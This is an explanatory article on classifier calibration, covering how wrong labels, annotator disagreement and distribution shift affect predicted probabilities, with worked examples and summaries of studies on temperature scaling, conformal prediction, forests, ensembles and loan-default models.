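Suppose 30 similar patients all have a disease, but one is wrongly labelled "healthy". A fully grown tree keeps splitting until that patient is alone in a leaf, and a new patient who lands there gets a disease probability of 0. If every leaf must hold at least 20 cases, the mislabelled patient shares a leaf with at least 19 others, and the estimate is at least 0.95 if the others are all labelled as having the disease.

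A minimum leaf size turns overconfidence into underconfidence. Suppose every patient in a region has the disease, but 20% of the training labels there are wrong. In an idealised forest, each fully grown tree places a new patient in a leaf with the nearest training case in its sample. The nearest case overall is in the samples of 63% of the trees, so those trees all place the patient with that case.

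| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, one case per leaf | 80% | 100% |
| Forest of such trees | 80% | 88% |
| One tree, 20 cases per leaf | over 99% | 80% |

If the nearest case has a wrong label, the single tree gives the wrong class a probability of 100%, while the forest gives it between 63% and 100%, with an average of 71%. Trees in a real forest also use different features, so they group the new patient with different neighbours. This makes the forest more accurate and less confident, closer to the last row.

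### Why boosting returns to them

Boosting fits each new tree to the differences y − p between the labels y and the predicted probabilities p. Suppose a group contains 20 positive cases, one of which is mislabelled as negative. If the model gives every case a probability of 0.95, the differences are 0.05 for each correctly labelled case and −0.95 for the mislabelled one. These add up to zero, so a new leaf that holds the whole group would leave the predictions unchanged. But a split that isolates the mislabelled case would still lower the training loss.

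The usual formula for a leaf's value gives −0.95 / (0.95 × 0.05) = −20 for the isolated case. With a learning rate of 0.1, one round lowers its log-odds from 2.94 to 0.94, and the probability for any new case in that leaf from 0.95 to 0.72. Later rounds lower it further.

Boosting libraries have settings that limit how much a model memorises wrong labels. XGBoost requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in a leaf to reach a minimum, 1 by default, where p is the predicted probability. If p is 0.95 for every case, the leaf needs at least 22 cases. Early stopping also helps, even if the held-out labels contain random errors, because memorising the training errors does not improve the log loss on the held-out cases.

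AdaBoost, an early boosting method, is more vulnerable to wrong labels because it uses an exponential loss. A case with a score of 3 on the wrong side gets a weight of exp(3), or about 20, whereas its weight under log loss can never exceed 1. In his 2001 paper on random forests, Breiman randomly changed 5% of the training labels and found that AdaBoost's error rate rose much more than the forests' on most data sets. He measured accuracy, so the result supports this explanation of boosting's vulnerability but doesn't show the effect on probabilities.

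### Errors in the calibration data

Wrong labels are especially harmful in the held-out data used for post-hoc calibration. Suppose a two-class model is correctly calibrated and has a margin of 6 on every held-out example, so it is right 99.75% of the time. If 2% of the held-out labels are flipped, its predictions match only 97.8% of them. The best margin for that frequency is 3.8, so temperature scaling gives T = 6/3.8 = 1.6 instead of 1. This would lower the probability for a harder case with a margin of 2 from 0.88, which was correct, to 0.78.

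Penso (2025) tested this on medical images in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. The networks were trained on clean labels, and only the calibration set contained wrong labels. The table gives the ECE in per cent for a 50-layer ResNet.

| Images | Uncorrected | Temperature from clean labels | Temperature with 20% wrong labels | Temperature adjusted for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
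| Chest X-rays | 4.51 | 1.35 | 11.84 | 1.26 |
| Skin lesions | 1.69 | 0.61 | 16.50 | 1.41 |
| Colon tissue | 11.50 | 2.30 | 12.90 | 2.52 |

With 20% wrong labels, temperature scaling was worse than no correction on all three kinds of image. The chosen temperature rose linearly with their share, because the wrong labels made the network look less accurate than it was.

Penso's adjustment inverts the formula for noisy frequencies. With nine classes and 20% wrong labels, an observed accuracy of 70% in a bin corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.70 − 0.025) / (0.80 − 0.025) = 87%. The method then sets the temperature to bring confidence as close as possible to these adjusted accuracies. This requires the rate of wrong labels, but doesn't require identifying which labels are wrong.

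That error rate usually has to be estimated, and the estimate can be inaccurate. Penso also trained networks on noisy labels with a method that estimates the error pattern during training. On the full chest X-ray data, where over 60% of the images are "no finding", the estimate was poor. With 5% wrong labels, the adjusted temperature gave an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary temperature scaling. But with 20% wrong labels, the adjustment reduced the ECE from 11.6% to 5.6%.

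These experiments suggest checking the calibration labels first if there is time to check only some of the data. With 20% wrong training labels, accuracy on colon tissue fell only from 85.3% to 84.5%, and temperature scaling on clean labels still brought ECE down to 2.0%. However, a single temperature cannot exactly undo the effect of wrong training labels. With two classes and 20% flips, restoring a true probability of 0.99 takes T = 0.29, but restoring 0.60 takes T = 0.59.

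### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Conformal prediction outputs sets of classes. When its calibration labels are wrong, these sets usually contain the true class more often than the target rate. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* with CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with labels from about 50 people per image. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority label in about 5% of the images. The sets had a target coverage of 90% and contained the majority label about 93% of the time. On artificial data with ten classes and 5% of labels flipped at random, coverage was about 94%.

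A simple equation explains the increase. If a share ε of the labels is replaced by random classes, the coverage of the noisy labels is

(1 − ε) × coverage of the true labels + ε × (average set size / K).

Calibration sets this total to 90%. If ε = 0.05 and the sets contain 1.5 of the ten classes on average, they cover the true label with probability (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 94%.

Wrong labels in the calibration data make the prediction sets larger, sometimes too large to be useful. With ε = 0.2 and a 90% coverage target, covering every true label contributes only 80 percentage points. The other 10 must come from random labels, so the average set has to contain half of all classes. If the error rate is known, Penso's method solves the equation for the true coverage and chooses the threshold accordingly. With 10,000 calibration cases and ε = 0.2, aiming for about 92.6% guarantees 90% coverage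 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of classes. According to *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), such methods reached the required coverage in tests even without this safety margin.

Wrong labels can also make prediction sets too small. Coverage fell in the artificial data when Einbinder and colleagues relabelled cases of the rarest classes as the most frequent one. They note that such errors are not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator can easily mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. A hospital whose annotators miss rare diseases therefore can't assume its prediction sets are large enough.

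### When annotators disagree

People sometimes disagree about a label without either side being simply wrong. If 60 of 100 people think one sentence follows from another and 40 do not, a forecast of 0.6 describes their judgments better than a forecast of 1.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to a single label per example with temperatures fitted to the spread of human labels. The tests used three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, a collection of ambiguous sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. In all nine combinations, the single-label temperature gave a worse Brier score against the human spread, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to the human spread was about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for language. Isotonic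 regression showed the same pattern.

Dogah attributes the gap to an assumption in temperature scaling that each case has one certain label, but log loss does not require this. If 60% of people would label each of many cases "follows", and one randomly chosen person labels each case, then 60% of the labels are "follows" and a forecast of 0.6 gives the lowest average log loss. A majority vote labels all these cases "follows", which moves the best forecast to 1. Recording individual judgments instead of the majority would therefore remove this bias, even with one judgment per case.

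Dogah fitted one temperature by log loss on ordinary validation data and the other by Brier score on half of the test data, so some of the gap may come from the different losses or from more ambiguous test sentences. Dogah also reports that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. For images, it grew only from 0.002 to 0.003. On one part of ChaosNLI, it grew from 0.045 to 0.053, but the largest model was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest. On the other part, the gap shrank as model size increased.

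Calibrating a model to the spread of human labels can worsen its calibration to the majority label. For DistilBERT, the smallest language model, this calibration improved the Brier score against the spread from 0.184 to 0.140 on the first part of ChaosNLI, but raised the ECE against the majority label from 0.091 to 0.130. Developers therefore have to decide whether the probability should refer to the majority label or the spread. Einbinder and colleagues treated CIFAR-10H labels that differed from the majority as mistakes, while Dogah treated this kind of disagreement as part of the right answer.

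The right target for a classifier's probabilities depends on whether anything beyond the annotators' opinions could settle the label. If six of ten radiologists see a tumour in an X-ray, a biopsy could check whether it is there, and a calibrated probability should match the share of similar patients whose biopsies find a tumour. That share could be 90% or 30% rather than 60%, because radiologists can make the same mistake. No such test exists for the grade of a film review, so the share of readers who would choose each grade is a reasonable target.

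## What happens to calibration when the data change after training?

Even if a hospital checks every label in its training data, its model's probabilities may be wrong for next year's patients if they differ from last year's. Whether the probabilities can be corrected without new labels depends on what has changed. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses a common division of shift into three kinds.

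| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Correction without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each kind of input is | the probability of each class, given the input | possible where old and new inputs overlap |
| Label shift | how common each class is | what the inputs of each class look like | possible |
| Concept shift | the probability of each class, given the input | possibly the inputs | impossible |

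Covariate shift can harm a calibrated model because of grouping loss, though it would not harm a model that gave the true probability for every input. In the earlier cancer-risk example, everyone in one half of the 0.6 group has cancer, and 20% of the other half do. If patients of the first type come to make up three quarters of the group, the share with cancer rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, so the forecast of 0.6 is 20 percentage points too low.

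The remedy is to weight each held-out case by how common such cases are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. Here the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the weighted frequency is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80, which matches the frequency in the new data. We can estimate the weights without labels for the new cases. But reweighting can't account for new patients of a type missing from the old data, because no held-out cases represent them.

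Concept shift cannot be detected from the inputs alone. In a recession, borrowers with the same income and debts default more often than before. Their applications look the same, so a lender can detect the change only from new outcomes. Real shifts often combine more than one kind, and Rahman and Tabassum do not assume which kind affects their loan data.

### Correcting for a new class frequency

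Suppose a developer trains a disease classifier on 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients. It gives a 0.80 probability of disease to 80 of the diseased patients and 20 of the healthy ones, so this forecast is calibrated. A clinic then uses the classifier on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. If diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before, the same share of each group gets this forecast, which makes 80 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 180 of the 9,000 healthy ones. Since 80 of these 260 patients have the disease, a calibrated forecast for them would be 0.31.

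In general, with π for the old frequency of the positive class and π′ for the new one,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

In the example, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × (1/9) = 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency, divides by its old frequency and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

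| Forecast at 50% prevalence | Corrected forecast at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

If the clinic doesn't know its new disease frequency, π′, it can estimate it from unlabelled patients. Rahman and Tabassum cite two such methods, from 2002 and 2018. A simple version counts how often the classifier predicts "diseased". Suppose the classifier predicts "diseased" for 80% of diseased and 10% of healthy patients in the old data, and for 17% of all patients at the clinic. Then 0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.17, which gives π′ = 0.10. This only works for a pure label shift. If the clinic also has a different scanner, the 80% and 10% rates may no longer hold.

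### Why the correction can fail for forests

Developers often change the class frequency on purpose. When positive cases are very rare, they may keep all of them for training but only a random share β of the negative ones, which is known as undersampling. The model's forecasts pₛ are then too high, and the usual correction is the odds formula in another form:

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ − pₛ + 1)

With β = 1/9, the correction again changes a predicted probability of 0.80 to 0.31. This should be the easiest case, because the developer chose β and doesn't have to estimate anything.

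Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found that the correction can still fail for random forests. They predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, Canada, where each case was one day in a 10 km by 10 km square. Only 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They trained forests of 500 fully grown trees on data from 1996 to 2011, keeping between 1% and 10% of the negative cases, and corrected the forecasts with the formula. The total number of fires a forest predicts for 2012 to 2016, which is the sum of its forecasts, should not depend on the share of negative cases kept or on how many features each split may choose from. Yet the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest.

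One cause is that the correction formula magnifies small differences between high forecasts. In a simulation with β = 0.03, Phelps and colleagues compared a forest that considered two features at each split with one that considered all ten. Trees that choose from more features resemble each other more, so their average is more extreme. Before the correction, the highest forecasts were 0.952 and 0.984, respectively, and the average forecasts were virtually identical. The correction lowered the highest forecasts to 0.373 and 0.649 and made the ten-feature forest's average forecast 4.9% higher than the other's.

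The other cause is bias in the trees themselves. Phelps and colleagues grew single trees on a million simulated cases and compared the average forecast on new cases with the average true probability. With nearly balanced classes, the two averages matched. With 6% positive cases, the forecasts were 19% too high on average, and with 2%, they were 23% too high. Keeping more negative cases makes the training data less balanced, so the bias grows with β. The formula does not remove this bias.

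This second result is the less certain of the two, and it is surprising because much of the literature reports that trees neglect rare classes. With normally distributed features, the bias was at most about 4%. On the wildfire data, the effect of β changed direction when the researchers removed four features, and using a different software package also changed the results. The magnifying effect, however, appeared in every configuration they tried.

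The formula requires forecasts that are calibrated for the undersampled data, but fully grown trees may not produce them. Phelps and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a correction, such as beta calibration, to labelled cases with the original class frequencies, though they did not test this.

### A fixed correction for moving data

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression use labelled cases, but normally from before the shift. An influential 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested such methods on changed data. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling worked on familiar data but frequently failed under even moderate shift.

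The fitted temperature depends only on how confident and how accurate the network was on the held-out cases. If those cases include no fog, two networks with the same outputs on them get the same temperature, even if fog would severely degrade one network and hardly affect the other.

The fixed correction may or may not still help after a shift, depending on the error it was fitted to remove. The invented figures below show one network that starts out overconfident and one that starts out underconfident. In both, the shift lowers accuracy more than confidence.

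| Network and data | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, familiar data | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Overconfident, shifted data | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Underconfident, familiar data | 86% | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident, shifted data | 70% | 72% | 82% |

On shifted data, the correction shrinks the overconfident network's calibration gap from 25 to 15 points but widens the underconfident network's gap from 2 to 12 points.

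### Newer image models

Some networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three established ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves did better still on these images, which were similar to the training data.

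The researchers then used ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of damage to the images, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. All the models became less accurate as severity rose. The ECE of the established models rose, but the ECE of the newer models fell, because they had been underconfident and their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence. ECE changed in the same directions on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected later by the original procedure. Compared with ImageNet, it was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the established ones.

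ImageNet-A is a harder dataset of 7,500 natural photographs, chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. This selection puts the ResNet at a disadvantage in any comparison. The established models were much worse calibrated on these images, while the newer models' expected calibration error (ECE) stayed about the same.

Correcting the newer models' calibration in advance made it worse once the shift was large enough. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and every other correction also raised it at those levels. Correction hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2, while ConvNeXt still benefited there but not on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer benefited on both sets, as expected of networks that start out overconfident. The newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones after correction, including under severe shift, so the harm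 is not a reason to prefer an older model.

These results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, using data sets of 780 to 109,309 images. On all four data sets, both convolutional networks, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than either transformer. When the researchers damaged the skin images in 15 ways, every model's ECE and error rate rose. BEiT deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE.

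The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from how the models were trained, particularly on huge collections of similar photographs, and not from their architecture. They did not test this by varying the training, and they used only one network per architecture, which is limited evidence for claims about whole generations of networks. The medical results are more relevant to a hospital.

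### Satellite images under cloud

In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, temperature scaling neither helped nor harmed calibration on average. The researchers took 16 networks that turn images into features, left them unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Eight of the networks had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one had random filters. The researchers tested them on four collections of satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The table gives the average ECE without correction.

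| Test images | Networks trained on satellite or aerial images | Networks trained on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Accuracy fell from 84% on undamaged images to 34% with cloud of severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and almost every network was overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 undamaged images slightly raised the ECE at severity 3, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite group and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the other group. Most of the networks were already well calibrated on undamaged images, so fitting the temperature on those images changed little.

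The averages combine increases and decreases in ECE. At severity 3, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite network, by 0.066 and raised that of Swin-Tiny, a network trained on ordinary photographs, by 0.069. Without temperature scaling, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of any network on undamaged images (0.064) and by far the lowest under cloud of severity 3 (0.09). This suggests that it started out underconfident, like the newer models on ImageNet. Across the 16 networks, the ranking by ECE on undamaged images was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

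Setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence for a person to check raised accuracy on the rest when the images were undamaged. This gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, because many of the wrong predictions were made with high confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible reason why networks that had learned from satellite images did worse. Cloud, noise and blur changed these networks' features less than the other group's, although accuracy dropped just as much. If the features barely change, the confidence that the classifier computes from them barely changes either. The evidence is a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but was among the better calibrated. The two groups also differed in size, architecture and training method. The image damage was simulated, so the exact values may not hold for real clouds.

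### Adjusting the temperature for each input

Standard temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input, whether an image is clear or cloudy. Density-aware calibration (Tomani and colleagues, 2023) sets a separate temperature for each input, based on how far the input's features lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data at several layers of the network.

If the rule is T = 1 + 0.5d, where d is the distance, a two-class network with a margin of 4 has a confidence of 0.96 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.79 at a distance of 4. However, developers still have to fit the rule on familiar data, where large distances are rare, and assume that the trend continues in unfamiliar data. The features of some of the satellite networks also moved little, so the distance might be too small to lower their confidence enough.

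Energy-based calibration, by Kim and Kwon (2024), uses information that softmax discards. The logits (3, 1, 0) and (103, 101, 100) give identical probabilities, but their energy, −log Σ exp(zₖ), is −3.2 for one and −103.2 for the other. The method works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature on held-out data.
2. Fit one bell curve to the energies of the held-out cases that the network classified correctly.
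3. Fit another to the energies of the cases it got wrong, together with images that have nothing to do with the task.
4. For a new input, lower the temperature in proportion to the height of the first curve at its energy, and raise it in proportion to the height of the second. Two fitted numbers set the strength of these changes.

If an input's energy is far from both curves, both heights are almost zero and only the ordinary temperature remains. The method therefore does not protect against such inputs.

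Kim and Kwon reported the best results on artificially damaged images when they combined the two methods. Their comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the energy and how much from the unrelated images, which ordinary temperature scaling does not use.

### Eight tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues separated the two explanations by also giving the unrelated images to the ordinary correction methods. They tested all the methods on shifts that occur in practice.

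| Task | Training data | Shifted test data | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | one type of scanner image | other scanners and image types | 4 |
| Disease in chest X-rays | one collection | another collection | 2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | United States | India and France | 5 |
| Tissue under the microscope | three hospitals | two other hospitals | 2 |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | some locations | other locations | 182 |
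| Everyday objects | photographs | sketches, paintings, clip art and others | 345 |
| Animals (Living17) | some subgroups of each class | other subgroups | 17 |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | some subgroups of each class | other subgroups | 30 |

For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, or five for the medical tasks. They trained each network separately with five losses (cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, and focal loss), for 420 models in total. They then compared ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling, two kinds of isotonic regression and energy-based calibration.

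The unrelated images were pictures of textures, the same for every task. The researchers labeled each one with equal probability for every class and added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. Every method was better calibrated under shift with these pictures than without them, and the methods that used them did not differ significantly. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, so the benefit came from the pictures rather than the energy.

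A small calculation suggests why pictures of textures can improve the calibration of a mammogram classifier. The two-class network discussed earlier has a constant margin of 4, and temperature scaling lowers its confidence to its accuracy of 90%. Now we add one texture picture for every ten cases and assume the network has a margin of 4 on these too. If the textures' labels count as half right, the average target is (10 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 11 = 0.86, so the temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17 and the confidence falls to 0.86.

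| Data | Accuracy | Error with ordinary temperature | Error with textures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Shifted | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

On this reading, the textures carry no information about the shift. They make the network less confident everywhere, which improves calibration if the shift makes it overconfident. This would explain why it didn't matter whether the textures resembled the task's images. It would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on shifted and on familiar data on five of the eight tasks, and why some methods with textures had a much higher ECE on familiar data.

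Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue images and changed little on chest X-rays, Living17 and Entity30.

Without post-hoc correction, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the best Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved the ECE compared with cross-entropy. Neither technique alone was as consistent. The combination also often worsened calibration on data like the training data.

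Pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from random weights, even when the latter used energy-based calibration. Size doesn't explain the advantage, because larger networks trained from random weights tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and the same Vision Transformer architecture did better with pretraining than without. Correction with textures improved the pretrained networks further, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. The satellite study doesn't contradict the advantage of pretraining, because both of its main groups were pretrained, but it shows that pretraining on images close to the task doesn't guarantee calibration under shift.

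### Ensembles under shift

Roschewitz and colleagues also combined models at random in groups of three. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the researchers used. Their best results in the study came from ensembles of pretrained networks, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

Correcting each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data, while correcting the average gave a lower ECE on familiar data for five of the tasks. An ensemble's probability for its predicted class cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the class. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a single member, so an average of calibrated members is likely to be underconfident on familiar data. Under shift, accuracy falls and the members disagree more, which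 lowers the ensemble's confidence too. A correction fitted to the average on familiar data removes the underconfidence that would have been useful under shift.

Textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, both on unshifted data and on several of the shifted sets. This fits the same explanation, because averaging the predictions of underconfident members makes the ensemble even more underconfident.

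Ensembles helped less reliably in the satellite study. Under cloud of severity 5, an ensemble lowered the ECE of one network by 0.182 but raised Prithvi's by 0.027. The ensemble's five members were simple classifiers using the same unchanged features, so they had little opportunity to disagree about what the cloud had hidden. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, but the added caution again made the probabilities less accurate on familiar data, with the ECE on undamaged images tripling from 0.036 to 0.108.

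### Tree models and tables

There is little evidence on calibration under shift for tree models and tabular data. Nobody appears to have compared forests, boosted trees and methods for correcting their calibration on the scale of the image studies. Recent work on tabular networks mostly addresses related questions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines how performance on familiar data relates to performance on shifted data, using three data sets on credit, lead exposure in children and voting. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests ways of detecting harmful shifts for TabPFN and a similar model on 14 data sets. Detection can show that a forecast of 0.8 is no longer reliable, but it doesn't provide a corrected probability.

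*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) tries to prepare a model for covariate shift. In each round, a simple model called an auditor looks for groups of cases in which the forecasts are wrong on average, and the method corrects those forecasts. In the cancer example, if the auditor found the two halves of the 0.6 group, the method would replace the forecast with 1.0 for one half and 0.2 for the other, which stay right however the mixture of the two halves changes. In experiments that started from linear models and random forests, decision-tree auditors reduced the average bias and the squared error under shift much more than linear or constant auditors did. The method works only for groups that the auditor can find in the old data, and it doesn't protect against concept shift.

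When new labels arrive, they can be used to correct a model's probabilities or to retrain it. Rahman and Tabassum studied 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 and evaluated their default forecasts year by year from 2010. They compared leaving the model alone, correcting it every year by isotonic regression on the previous year's outcomes, and retraining it every year on the last three years. They also tried rules that correct the probabilities only when the data have changed moderately and the ECE is high, and retrain the model only when the data have changed severely. The rule they selected cut the cost of updating by about 73% compared with yearly retraining, with a modest loss in how well the model separated good loans from bad. Its performance also varied less from year to year.

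That last advantage is easy to overrate. The stability measure adds up the yearly changes in ECE and in ranking quality, so a model with an ECE of 0.10 every year counts as perfectly stable, while one that alternates between 0.01 and 0.02 does not. The cost figures also depend on the assumption that retraining costs five times as much as a correction. In real lending, many of last year's borrowers who will eventually default have not yet defaulted, so the labels needed for a correction are late or incomplete.
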